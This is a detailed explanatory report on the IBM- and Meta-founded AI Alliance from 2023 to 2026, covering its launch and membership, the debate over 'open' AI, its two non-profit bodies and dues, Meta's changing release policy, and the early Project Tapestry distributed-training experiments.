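# The AI Alliance founded by IBM and Meta, 2023 to 2026

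## Why did IBM and Meta launch the AI Alliance, and who joined?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, science agencies and non-profit groups that promotes openly developed artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023 with 57 organisations on the founding list. At the time, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept some of the most prominent AI models closed, and officials in Washington and Brussels were working out how to treat models that anyone could download. IBM and Meta wanted the rules to leave room for open development, and both had businesses that stood to gain from it.

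### Open, open-weight and closed models

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numerical parameters that a developer sets by training it on data. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, or partly retrain it for a new purpose. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, was a prominent open-weight model.

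Open-source AI is supposed to go further and, like open-source software, be free for anyone to use, study, modify and share. The analogy is awkward because a programmer who wants to change software needs only its source code. Someone changing a model might need the trained model, its training data, the code that prepared the data and the code that governed the training, as Stefano Maffulli pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024). Maffulli then ran the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. People disagree about how many of these components a developer must release to call a model open source.

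### The argument over safety

Weiss reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023) that OpenAI, Google and Amazon cited both competition and safety as reasons to keep their models closed. OpenAI had started as a non-profit with openness in its name, but by February 2023, as Chatham House recounts, it was writing that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness".

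On launch day, O'Brien (2023) summarized the arguments about open-source AI for the Associated Press in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had conceded that April that commercial incentives worked against open source. He also worried about a future system too powerful to publish, such as one that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the more immediate danger that people could use existing models to spread disinformation during elections.

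Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models. He thought talk of doomsday was helping those who wanted to ban open research. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called it "a classic regulatory capture approach", in which established firms stir up fear to win rules that hold back their rivals. Both men were attacking the closed developers' motives, which does little to answer Sutskever's worry, since a company can lobby in its own interest and still be right about a risk.

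When the alliance launched, governments were still deciding how to treat openly released AI. In his executive order on AI, President Biden recognised "substantial benefits to innovation" from published model weights but also security risks, including that users could remove a model's safeguards. He gave his commerce secretary until July 2024 to recommend a policy. European negotiators were still debating an exemption for free and open-source AI components and were due to meet the day after the launch.

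IBM itself tied the Alliance to this policy fight. On launch day, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab published a post that combined the news with IBM's advice to lawmakers. He argued that they should regulate how people apply AI and reject any licensing of the technology itself, because licensing would constrain open innovation. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes the post at length.

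### Was it a counterweight to the Frontier Model Forum?

The closed developers already had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised safety research, a public library of evaluations and secure ways to share information about risks with governments. They limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy "frontier models". They defined these as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so a university that adapts other people's models could not qualify.

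The press discussed the two bodies together. O'Brien mentioned the Forum straight after LeCun's accusation of lobbying, and Futurum Group's analyst cited it as a reminder that not everyone favoured open source. An unsigned newsletter article, *Champion for Openness*, used the word "counterweight", but it described the opponents as commercial interests threatened by open source, not the Forum. IBM and Meta did not mention the Forum in the launch announcement, nor did Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, in the essay he published the same morning.

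In *The future of AI is too important*, Gil (2023) warned of "consolidated control of AI" by a small number of companies with a closed vision for the industry. When Weiss asked which institutions he thought had dominated the past year's conversation, Gil replied "You know who," without naming any.

Gil's essay opened with the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days that November. Bloomberg's *Meta, IBM Create Industrywide AI Alliance to Share Technology* (2023) set the launch against the same background. The turmoil cannot have been the reason for the Alliance, because Gil wrote that the organisers had been at work for six months. If his dating is right, they began around June, which was also before the Forum's founders had announced anything.

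### The six objectives

In the launch announcement, the AI Alliance set six objectives for projects that it planned to "start or enhance":

1. Evaluation and safety tools: develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and other resources for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools, and encourage developers to use them.
2. Open foundation models: advance the supply of open general-purpose models that others can adapt, including multilingual models, models that handle several kinds of data, and science models for problems in areas such as climate and education.
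3. Hardware software: support a wider range of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, by contributing to the software that makes them usable and getting more people to adopt it.
4. Skills and research: build AI skills around the world, support exploratory research, and bring academics and students into work on models and tools.
5. Information for policymakers: produce educational material for the public and for lawmakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation".
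6. Open development initiatives: launch efforts that encourage safe and beneficial open development, and hold events to show how members use open technology.

The founders attached no number, deadline or budget to any of these. Because they wrote "enhance", they could also count work that members had already started. "Precision regulation" was IBM's own phrase, which New used that day to mean regulating applications rather than the technology itself, so the coalition adopted part of IBM's policy programme from the start.

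Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, described the alliance's purpose more loosely than the press did. He said members would share tools and knowledge to help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". This fits the alliance's objectives fairly well, since closed developers can also use benchmarks and better chip software. It also means that Meta led the launch without promising to publish any future model.

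### Who joined, and who did not

Sorted by type, the 57 names on the founding list look like this:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI |
| Universities and university-based institutes | 20 | Yale, ETH Zurich, University of Tokyo, Indian Institute of Technology Bombay |
| Non-profit foundations and research groups | 6 | Linux Foundation, MLCommons, Partnership on AI, Fast.ai |
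| Public science bodies | 5 | NASA, the US National Science Foundation, CERN |
| Hospitals | 1 | Cleveland Clinic |

The total slightly overstates the number of independent organisations. IBM owns Red Hat, and Travis Oliphant had founded and was running both Quansight and OpenTeams. Some universities joined through a single division, as Berkeley did through its College of Computing, Data Science, and Society.

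Members joined for different reasons. Computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay hoped to build speech and language models for more languages and accents. Ion Stoica, co-founder of the AI platform company Anyscale, said in *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (Shein, 2023) that open models could be publicly inspected and certified in a way that proprietary ones could not. Partnership on AI was a less obvious member. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped found the non-profit in 2016, as IT Business noted, but all three stayed out of the Alliance.

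Joining the AI Alliance committed members to very little. The alliance planned to form working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee, but its announcement mentioned no fee, minimum contribution or duty to release anything. Members would start and run their own projects, which others could join as they saw fit, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*. Gil told Weiss that the organisers were still working out the governance, which might lead to a separate non-profit.

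A few members made concrete offers. The National Science Foundation said that researchers would get the Alliance's tools through its pilot of a national AI research resource, and Red Hat offered members the use of its OpenShift software platforms. The most widely repeated figure was the more than $80 billion that corporate members spent on research and development, which impressed Strechay and Vellante in *IBM and Meta Platforms bet on open-source AI Alliance*. That was the companies' own spending, which they had not pledged to the Alliance.

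Several leading AI developers were not founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Some developers of open models were also missing. *Champion for Openness* pointed to the groups behind GPT-Neo and Mistral, whose models had more permissive licences than Llama 2.

### What analysts made of it

Andy Thurai of the advisory firm Constellation Research was the most dismissive. In *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023), he listed the companies that were missing and several existing tools for measuring performance and fairness, and said he was not sure what the Alliance was offering. One of those tools, MLPerf, came from MLCommons, a founding member, so the Alliance had people who could do this work, but they were already doing it without the Alliance. He told SiliconANGLE, in *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023), that the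 launch seemed "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete". He thought IBM could gain if other members adopted its chips, cloud and software, but saw little benefit for anyone else.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group thought Meta would gain more than IBM. He told IT Business that Microsoft already offered Meta's models on its Azure cloud, so IBM could not claim a special advantage from hosting them. Mark Zuckerberg had explained Meta's interest to investors. He said that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily add their innovations to its own products.

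In Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up*, Pierre Ferragu's team at New Street Research called the group "an alliance against leaders". The team said its members wanted common standards to prevent Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft from building closed ecosystems around themselves. This explanation fits the third objective. AMD, Intel and Cerebras all sold chips in a market that Nvidia dominated, and software that runs equally well on any accelerator would help each of them. New Street also noted that similar coalitions, such as the Open RAN effort led by Nokia in telecoms equipment, had not benefited the companies that led them.

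The more optimistic analysts qualified their forecasts. Futurum Group's analyst expected useful cooperation among firms that had so far worked together in pairs, but warned that developing standards can take years. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy said success would depend on how fast members agreed and whether they put substantial money into research. Rob Strechay of theCUBE Research thought not joining could become a problem if governments came to treat the Alliance as an important partner.

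### What did "open" mean?

IBM and Meta launched an alliance for open AI without defining "open". When Lazzaro asked for a definition, Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president of AI research, said the Alliance did not have a view yet and would set up a working group to form one. He thought openness came in degrees and imagined a framework for releasing models at various levels of openness. Lazzaro suspected that Meta was changing the ideals of open source instead of meeting them, and quoted researchers who had called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest" that summer.

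Critics objected to Llama's licence and to Meta's decision not to disclose the model's training data. The licence restricted commercial use in products with more than 700 million users, as Tech Monitor reported, and limited what people could use the model for, whereas the accepted definition of open-source software rules out restrictions on use. Zuzanna Warso of the non-profit Open Future doubted, in MIT Technology Review, that anyone can properly study a model without knowing what data went into it. Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation replied that developers were adapting Llama 2 in all sorts of projects regardless, and that there should be some name for a model that is only partly open.

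Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, had co-written a paper in August 2023 on how closed many "open" projects were. The paper also argued that training a leading model takes so much data and computing power that smaller players stay at a disadvantage, however much the large ones publish and whatever licence they use.

The Open Source Initiative published its own definition of open source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer release the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for others to replicate the system. Meta disagreed, and a spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition", according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Some open-source veterans also disliked the definition.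 Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, called it flawed in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

The Open Source Initiative argued in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta's terms for Llama also fail the older software definition, because they discriminate between users and restrict fields of use. This argument does not depend on accepting the 2024 definition.

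In 2025 or later, the Alliance offered its own working definition in *Defining Open Source AI*. Under this definition, a developer should release the weights and the code needed to run the model, with documentation and under a permissive licence. The Alliance classed the release of training data and training code as "open science", which it encouraged but did not require, and it named Llama first among its examples. The definition addresses the complaint about data by making the release of data optional, but it does not resolve the problem with Llama's licence. In ordinary open-source usage, a permissive licence is one like Apache or MIT, which lets anyone use the work for any purpose, whereas Llama's terms restrict some uses.

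The EU's AI Act exempts certain open-source projects from some of its stricter requirements, so a narrow legal definition of open source could deprive Meta and other developers of open-weight models of an advantage. The AI Alliance warned regulators against adopting one, arguing that it would weaken developers' incentive to release their best models.

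## Who runs and pays for the Alliance, and does Meta still lead it?

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance before they had settled how to run it. In January 2024, David Kotz, provost of founding member Dartmouth College, was still asking what members would do together and what "the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group" were. The college newspaper, The Dartmouth, reported his questions in *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth’s entry into AI Alliance* (2024). Dartmouth had joined after an IBM manager who used to do research there contacted one of its engineering professors.

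Early in 2024, the AI Alliance set up two working groups, one on safety tools and one on policy advocacy. By December, it had a steering committee and 12 major groups with more than 1,200 collaborators.

### Two non-profit bodies

On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit organisations, partly to raise large sums of money.

The Community is the research and education arm, organised under section 501(c)(3), which covers charitable, educational and scientific bodies. It manages open-source projects and charges its members nothing. Donors to such charities can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but US law limits how much the charities can lobby.

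The Association is a 501(c)(6) trade association, set up to promote its members' common business interests. It charges dues and may lobby much more freely than a charity can. The AI Alliance tells prospective members that donations to the Association are not tax-deductible. Companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share spent on lobbying.

The Alliance can therefore try to influence legislation through one body and seek grants and donations through the other. The two overlap considerably. Association members automatically join the Community, and the same people handle marketing and finance for both. The Alliance said in a July 2026 webinar that the Association would also help raise funds for open-source projects, including Project Tapestry, the Alliance's programme to train a shared model across institutions. The Alliance has variously called the Association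 the AI Alliance Industry Association, the Open Source AI Association and, in its privacy policy of May 2026, the AI Alliance Innovation Association.

The Community's tax status is less settled than the Alliance first suggested. The Alliance called it "a registered 501(c)(3) organization" in June 2025 and "a U.S. 501(c)(3) nonprofit" in the 2026 privacy policy. But according to a notice at the foot of the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page in November 2026, the application for tax-exempt status was still pending with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). This does not indicate wrongdoing, because a new charity can operate while it waits and the IRS can backdate its approval. The earlier descriptions were premature, though, if they meant that the IRS had recognised the Community, and donors cannot yet be sure that their gifts are tax-deductible.

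### The boards and the steering committee

The Alliance announced in June 2025 that Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, would co-chair the boards of both bodies with a representative from Meta, whom the Alliance did not name.

The other four seats on the Community's board went to Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery, Greg Lindahl of the web archive Common Crawl, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, and an unnamed representative of ETH Zurich. The Association's board had only two other members: Christopher Nguyen, chief executive of the industrial AI company Aitomatic, and Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow. The founders would therefore hold half the board seats at the Association, which lobbies, and a third at the Community, which handles research. The Alliance expected both boards to grow.

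The steering committee drew its members from 20 organisations across industry, government, universities and non-profits, which gave universities and smaller members a say in the technical programme. Its job was to guide the strategy of the Alliance's projects and follow their progress, while the boards oversaw the two legal bodies. A company could also pay for a seat through the most expensive tier of Association membership, which was by invitation only. It is unclear how many members got their seats that way.

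IBM has been more visible than Meta in the daily running of the Alliance. Annunziata led it, and Agata Ferretti, who coordinates its work in Europe, is based at IBM's research lab in Zurich. By August 2026 the Alliance listed a seven-person team, including Ferretti, that covered technology, partnerships, marketing, communications and finance. Who pays most of them is not public.

### How many members, and how many pay?

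The Alliance grew from 57 members at its launch to more than 140 in 23 countries a year later, and to more than 180 by June 2025. It had 195 in 29 countries in February 2026, according to IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026). By July it had 205, still in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's invitation to an Alliance briefing, *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. Growth has slowed, from more than 80 added organisations in the first year to about 65 in the next 19 months.

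Despite the totals, the Alliance also has few members in some parts of the world. When TechFinitive's *As AI Alliance celebrates its first birthday we ask IBM* (2024) pointed out that only two members were in Africa, Annunziata conceded, "It's not perfect," and said that a major university was about to join. The Indonesian chapter opened in 2026 with one new member, Ciputra University, although others had applied.

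These counts measure how many organisations have joined, which is free. AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* says applicants should have their executives' backing and be ready to commit resources to significant projects. Once admitted, they are supposed to contribute time, staff or other assets to at least one working group or project. The Alliance has not reported how many of the 205 do so, and a university with one professor in a working group counts the same as IBM.

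It also has not reported how many members pay. In July 2026, the AI Alliance's page advertising the Association listed "200+ member organizations", including IBM, Meta, Intel and Sony. That is roughly the membership of the whole coalition, so a company's appearance on the page does not show that it pays dues.

### Dues and fundraising targets

In early 2026 the AI Alliance published these annual dues for companies that wanted to join the Association:

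| Tier | Annual dues | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor member, by invitation | $75,000 | Seat on the programme steering committee, lead or joint lead of a working group, keynote slot at an event |
| Large company (1,000 or more people) or major supporter | $50,000 | All working groups, early access to research, two opinion pieces a year |
| Medium company (100 to 999) or supporter | $15,000 | All working groups, early access to research, one opinion piece a year |
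| Small company (1 to 99) | $1,250 | All working groups, early access to research |

By July the Alliance had replaced these tiers with Platinum, Gold, Silver and a tier for start-ups and small firms, and it no longer listed prices. Platinum members get a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote for it. Dues now pay mainly for policy work and advocacy, so the companies that pay most have the most say over the Association's positions.

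The Alliance set much larger targets for its 2026 campaign, which covers both bodies. It wants more than $100 million for open data, models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks), and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing. A GPU-year is one year's use of a graphics processor, the type of chip that commonly trains AI models. It also wants 500 organisations and 10,000 individuals contributing to open-source AI, and a wider network of 250,000 people.

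Dues could not come close to paying for this. If all 205 members had joined the Association at the early-2026 anchor rate, together they would have paid about $15.4 million a year, and many members are universities and non-profits that would never pay that rate. The rest would have to come from large donations, grants or companies' own project budgets. When the Alliance set out the targets, it did not say how much money it had already raised, and there is no known public figure for the cash or computing time it has received since.

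### Does Meta still help to lead it?

Meta co-founded the Alliance and apparently still belongs to it, but there is little evidence that Meta has helped lead it since the incorporation. Ten months after the Alliance promised Meta a co-chair on each board, its *Leadership* page still listed both of Meta's seats as "To be announced". That could have been ordinary delay, since ETH Zurich had not filled its seat either.

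By August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page no longer listed either organisation. Annunziata was now the Community's chairman, with no co-chair, and the only person still listed on the Association's board. The Alliance never listed anyone from Meta in either seat, though someone may have held one.

Meta was still part of the Alliance in early 2026. When the Alliance expanded to Indonesia that February, Berni Moestafa, Meta's head of public policy there, spoke of "our partnership with IBM in the AI Alliance". Meta was also among the member names displayed in July. It appears to be a prominent member but to have left IBM to run the organisation.

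IBM's position has since become less clear. In late November 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page no longer listed Annunziata and named no one under the Association's board. Kaushik Bhatta's title had changed from "Partner and Director of Ecosystems" to "Partner, Director AI Alliance". The new title suggests that someone had revised the page deliberately, perhaps after a change in leadership. But the Association presumably still has directors, so the list is probably incomplete, and no known announcement confirms that Annunziata has left.

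### Yann LeCun's return without Meta

Yann LeCun, who had attacked lobbying by developers of closed AI models when the Alliance launched, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. He left to start AMI Labs, which works on world models, AI systems meant to learn how the world behaves. In April 2026 the AI Alliance appointed him Chief Science Advisor to guide its scientific direction, and Project Tapestry in particular. By August he was also listed as a member of the Community's board.

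LeCun has represented the Alliance in public since then, including at the United Nations in June (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). His appointment gave the Alliance a Turing Award winner but did not restore Meta's place in the leadership, because he no longer worked at Meta. In the announcement, which came eight days after Meta released a closed model of its own, LeCun argued that AI "should not be controlled by a handful of private entities through proprietary products".

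### Meta's changing policy on open models

Meta had started working with the closed developers long before that. It joined the Frontier Model Forum with Amazon on 20 May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Updates*), less than six months after the Alliance's launch. According to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*, Nick Clegg said that Meta would use the Forum to work out with the other members which safety practices work best for their models and products.

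Meta could belong to both bodies without contradiction, since a company can publish its models and still share safety research with companies that do not. But its decision to join both weakens the idea that they are opposing camps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six companies after the expansion, and Meta was the only one that had also founded the Alliance.

The bigger change came in what Meta released. It published four generations of Llama between 2023 and 2025. On 30 June 2025, ten days after the Alliance announced its incorporation, Mark Zuckerberg created a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose executives were reportedly discussing a proprietary model within weeks. The division's Muse models have been a mixture of open and closed:

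| Model | Release | Can outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes, under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes, under the permissive Apache licence |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Yes, under Meta's own licence |

Meta promoted Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, as able to run on a personal computer. Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released it on 15 October, carrying out a plan from August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights raise distinct concerns.

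Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described the release as a conditional change of direction. According to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark Open was less capable than Muse Wonder, which it had released earlier the same week. The reversal was only partial, because Meta now publishes strong models but keeps its best one closed, whereas Llama, which it published, had been its flagship.

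Meta released Muse Spark Open with "limited commercial terms", which it said allow "many developers" to use the model for free. That implies that some developers cannot use it for free, so the model probably doesn't meet the Alliance's working definition of open-source AI, which requires a permissive licence. Glimmer's Apache licence meets that requirement. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open did not mention the Alliance or suggest that Meta's membership influenced the decision.

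## What has the Alliance produced?

Members of the AI Alliance have released a great deal of open software, data and AI models since 2023, but much of it is their own work rather than the Alliance's. Meta published Llama 2 before the Alliance existed, and IBM and ServiceNow run research labs that release software with or without a coalition to promote it. The Alliance deserves credit for a project if it built it, brought the builders together or gave them something they lacked.

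### Core and supported projects

The Alliance has published very different counts of its projects. One is more than 30. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Annunziata gave a count of more than 100 at an Alliance event in 2026. The larger count probably includes many projects that members run themselves.

The AI Alliance owns its core projects, which it also calls managed projects, while supported projects stay under the control of the members that brought them. Both kinds must meet the Alliance's minimum standards for transparency, permissive licensing, community conduct and opportunities for outsiders to contribute. The Alliance gives supported projects some publicity, but the members still do most of the work on them.

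Dates on the AI Alliance's blog don't reliably show when a project began. The Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 and had announced the Indonesian expansion in February, but the blog entries for both are dated 16 April.

### Tools, data and benchmarks

Docling is the best-known piece of software associated with the Alliance. It converts PDFs and other documents into structured text that AI models can use, analyzing each page's layout to preserve headings, tables and reading order. The Alliance describes it as developed by IBM Research and "supported by the AI Alliance", and most of the credit belongs to IBM. IBM made Docling public in 2024 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. Tens of thousands of people have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows interest rather than use.

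IBM built Data Prep Kit, a toolkit for cleaning and transforming large datasets before training. It runs on anything from one computer to a cluster, and the Alliance published tutorials for it.

The Alliance's main data project is its Open Trusted Data Initiative, which catalogues datasets whose sources and licences are documented. The best-known dataset associated with it is Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the French company Pleias assembled and released in November 2024. The Alliance helped to store and process the collection, which was useful because storage and computing are expensive for a small company.

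GEO-Bench-2 tests models that learn general patterns from satellite and aerial images and can then be adapted to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. It builds on a 2023 benchmark led by ServiceNow researchers, so this line of work also began outside the Alliance. Researchers from IBM, ServiceNow and other institutions assembled 19 datasets and grouped them by the abilities they test, such as handling high-resolution images or many wavelengths of light. No model was best at everything, so someone choosing a model for flood mapping can learn more from results on the relevant group than from an overall ranking.

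Several other projects concern AI agents. Developers build agents with competing software frameworks, and a tool written for one framework, such as a function that searches a database, often won't work in another. Gofannon, a core project that the Alliance introduced in April 2025, lets developers write a tool once and use it in several frameworks. CUBE does the same for benchmarks, so developers don't have to adapt each one for every agent system.

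The Alliance announced Dana and OpenDXA as its own releases, although Aitomatic built both. Dana is a programming language that generates code from descriptions in ordinary language, and OpenDXA is a framework for industrial agents. Aitomatic's chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, is also Tapestry's chief architect, which makes it especially hard to separate the company's work from the Alliance's. The AI Alliance blog dates the announcement 18 November 2025, but this looks like a reposting date, because two unrelated posts have the same date. One of them introduces DoomArena, which ServiceNow researchers had published that April. DoomArena tests how agents handle attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

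SemiKong, a language model for semiconductor manufacturing, is a better example of members producing something together. Aitomatic, FPT Software and the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron brought different expertise to the model, which they released in 2024. They made it by further training Llama 3 on specialist material, so it still depended on an open-weight model that Meta had designed and trained alone.

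### How Project Tapestry is supposed to work

The Alliance wants its members to train the underlying model together through Project Tapestry. On the Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, Yann LeCun argues that most of the world only downloads open-weight models, while a few companies decide how to make them. Annunziata goes further, saying that such models are not truly open because their developers typically hide the training data and methods. That standard is stricter than the Alliance's own definition of open-source AI.

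The plan took shape around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in early 2026. In May about 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris to work out the design. As the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes it, training would go in a cycle:

1. Every partner, or "node", receives a copy of the same base model.
2. Each node continues to train its copy on its own data and computers.
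3. The node sends back the change in the model's weights, but not the data that caused it.
4. The project reviews the changes and merges them into a new base model. The simplest way to merge them is to take their average and add it to the old weights.
5. The nodes receive the new base model and start again.

A partner can adapt the base model to its own language, laws or industry at any point. The Alliance calls the result a "sovereign derivative" because the partner would own it and could run it without anyone else's permission. Nguyen told the workshop that the design should prevent "capture", in which a company changes its strategy and takes the technology away from the other participants.

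Partners would still share some data. Workshop participants discussed four arrangements: openly shared data, data that the consortium may train on but not redistribute, data that stays on a partner's computers, and data that a partner uses only for its own derivative. A national archive might share old newspapers openly and use confidential records only for its own derivative.

Private data can leak even when partners keep it on their own systems, because a recipient can sometimes infer details of the training data from a change in weights. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site, a provisional security group is to study this leakage and possible defences. These include secure aggregation, which combines the partners' changes without revealing any individual change, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record.

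Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead the design, wants maintainers to be able to review each contribution and undo a bad one, which is much harder if secure aggregation hides the individual contributions. Maintainers would also have considerable power, since they would decide whose changes enter the shared model. The AI Alliance plans to have a board of representatives from the major contributors govern the project. This would spread that power among the largest partners but might leave small ones with little say.

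The project would not be fully independent at first, because the base-model group plans to start with an existing open-weight model. It plans to move to the consortium's own models once it has enough computing power, data and experience.

### What the first experiments found

The Alliance completed its first experiments, which it calls Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The four participating sites were BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and two identified in the Alliance's summary only as Sydney and Virginia. In two proofs of concept, they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, while each site's training data stayed in place. The Alliance describes the next step as going from two nodes to many, which suggests that each run linked only two sites.

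The most important result was that halving the number of times the sites merged their models, with total training held constant, made the merged model about a third worse. A likely explanation is that two copies of a model drift apart as they train on different data. The longer they go without merging, the less their changes fit together and the more is lost by averaging them.

This is a problem for a project that wants to train very large models over ordinary long-distance connections. The weights of a model as large as Meta's Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and every site would have to exchange about that much at each merge unless it compressed the changes. Tapestry's organisers say earlier research showed that widely separated sites can match conventional training, in which the processors stay closely synchronised. Milestone Zero does not refute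 that, but it suggests that reducing communication can make results considerably worse. The Alliance's summary gives neither the sizes of the models nor the measure behind "a third worse", so it is hard to tell how the gap would change at a larger scale.

Unequal hardware caused a second difficulty. The Indian site had more processors and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Tapestry is meant to improve the shared model with everyone's data, but the Indian site's model gained little from the Australian data. The same could happen on a larger scale if a rich country trained alongside a university with a few machines, unless the organisers gave slower sites more time or divided the work differently.

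The system handled interruptions better. When one site dropped off the network, the other kept training from the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit. An international project needs this resilience. The limit on waiting keeps fast sites busy, but it also makes it easier for them to get too far ahead of slow ones.

The least encouraging finding was that continued training on culturally grounded material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A user asking for advice about a family dispute would therefore probably get much the same advice as before, even if the model chose more locally typical answers on a questionnaire.

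In June the AI Alliance had said that Tapestry and its Vietnamese partners had "already made progress" in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. Survey answers alone could have supported that claim, but the later result makes it much less impressive. To its credit, the Alliance published the disappointing result prominently and made it a main subject of the next round of work.

### Partners and comparable projects

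BharatGen is Tapestry's most substantial partner. It is a publicly funded Indian effort to build AI models for the country's languages, with close ties to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The AI Alliance (2026) announced on 19 June that BharatGen would anchor India's part in the project and immediately begin co-leading the work on distributed training. In November, BharatGen, IBM and the Indian cloud company NxtGen published a reference architecture for sovereign AI in India, according to the AI Alliance blog.

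The consortium also includes Monash, Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University. India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) reported Monash's involvement on 20 October, seven weeks after the university's site finished the first experiments. The privacy group OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, joined for the next round. In Vietnam, the project is working with the National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT.

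Other governments have made weaker commitments. Vincent Caldeira of Red Hat told FutureCIO (2026) that Japan, India and "a number of governments" had expressed interest, which is much less than supplying data or processors. Caldeira is not an independent source, because he attended the Paris workshop and works for an IBM subsidiary.

The Alliance argues that Tapestry is new because its partners share no employer, legal jurisdiction or hardware, and no single authority controls the training. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a similar project in which three US nuclear-security laboratories trained a language model together without pooling everything at one site. Those laboratories all belong to the same government network, whereas Tapestry needs organisations in different countries to agree on rules.

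Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes a model with 72 billion parameters that the company was already training across the world through a network anyone could join. The company called an early version the most powerful model yet pretrained in a decentralised way. Covenant's run makes it harder to present globally distributed training itself as Tapestry's achievement. Tapestry's harder task is to persuade institutions to contribute what they learn from private data while keeping control of that data.

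### How far is Tapestry from the frontier?

The Alliance says there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will not use a locally controlled model that is much worse than the leading ones. By that standard, a modest shared model would not be enough, however well the partners governed it. Antoine Bosselut, who works on the Swiss open model Apertus, warned the Paris workshop that a coalition must manage expectations carefully.

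The Alliance's roadmap puts any attempt at a frontier model well into the future:

| Planned date | Main goals |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | First agreements and sponsors, demonstrations, prototype data catalogue |
| September 2026 | First version of the training platform, initial legal framework for data |
| End of 2026 | Small base model trained from scratch, first sovereign derivatives |
| First half of 2027 | Early use in government and industry, larger training runs |
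| Summer 2027 or later | Frontier-scale effort, if there is enough computing power, data and money |

At the end of September, the AI Alliance described Milestone Zero and its expanding partnerships as "significant progress" in *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026). That is fair insofar as a new consortium got several sites to train together within five months of its launch, but the experiments did little to establish progress in model performance.

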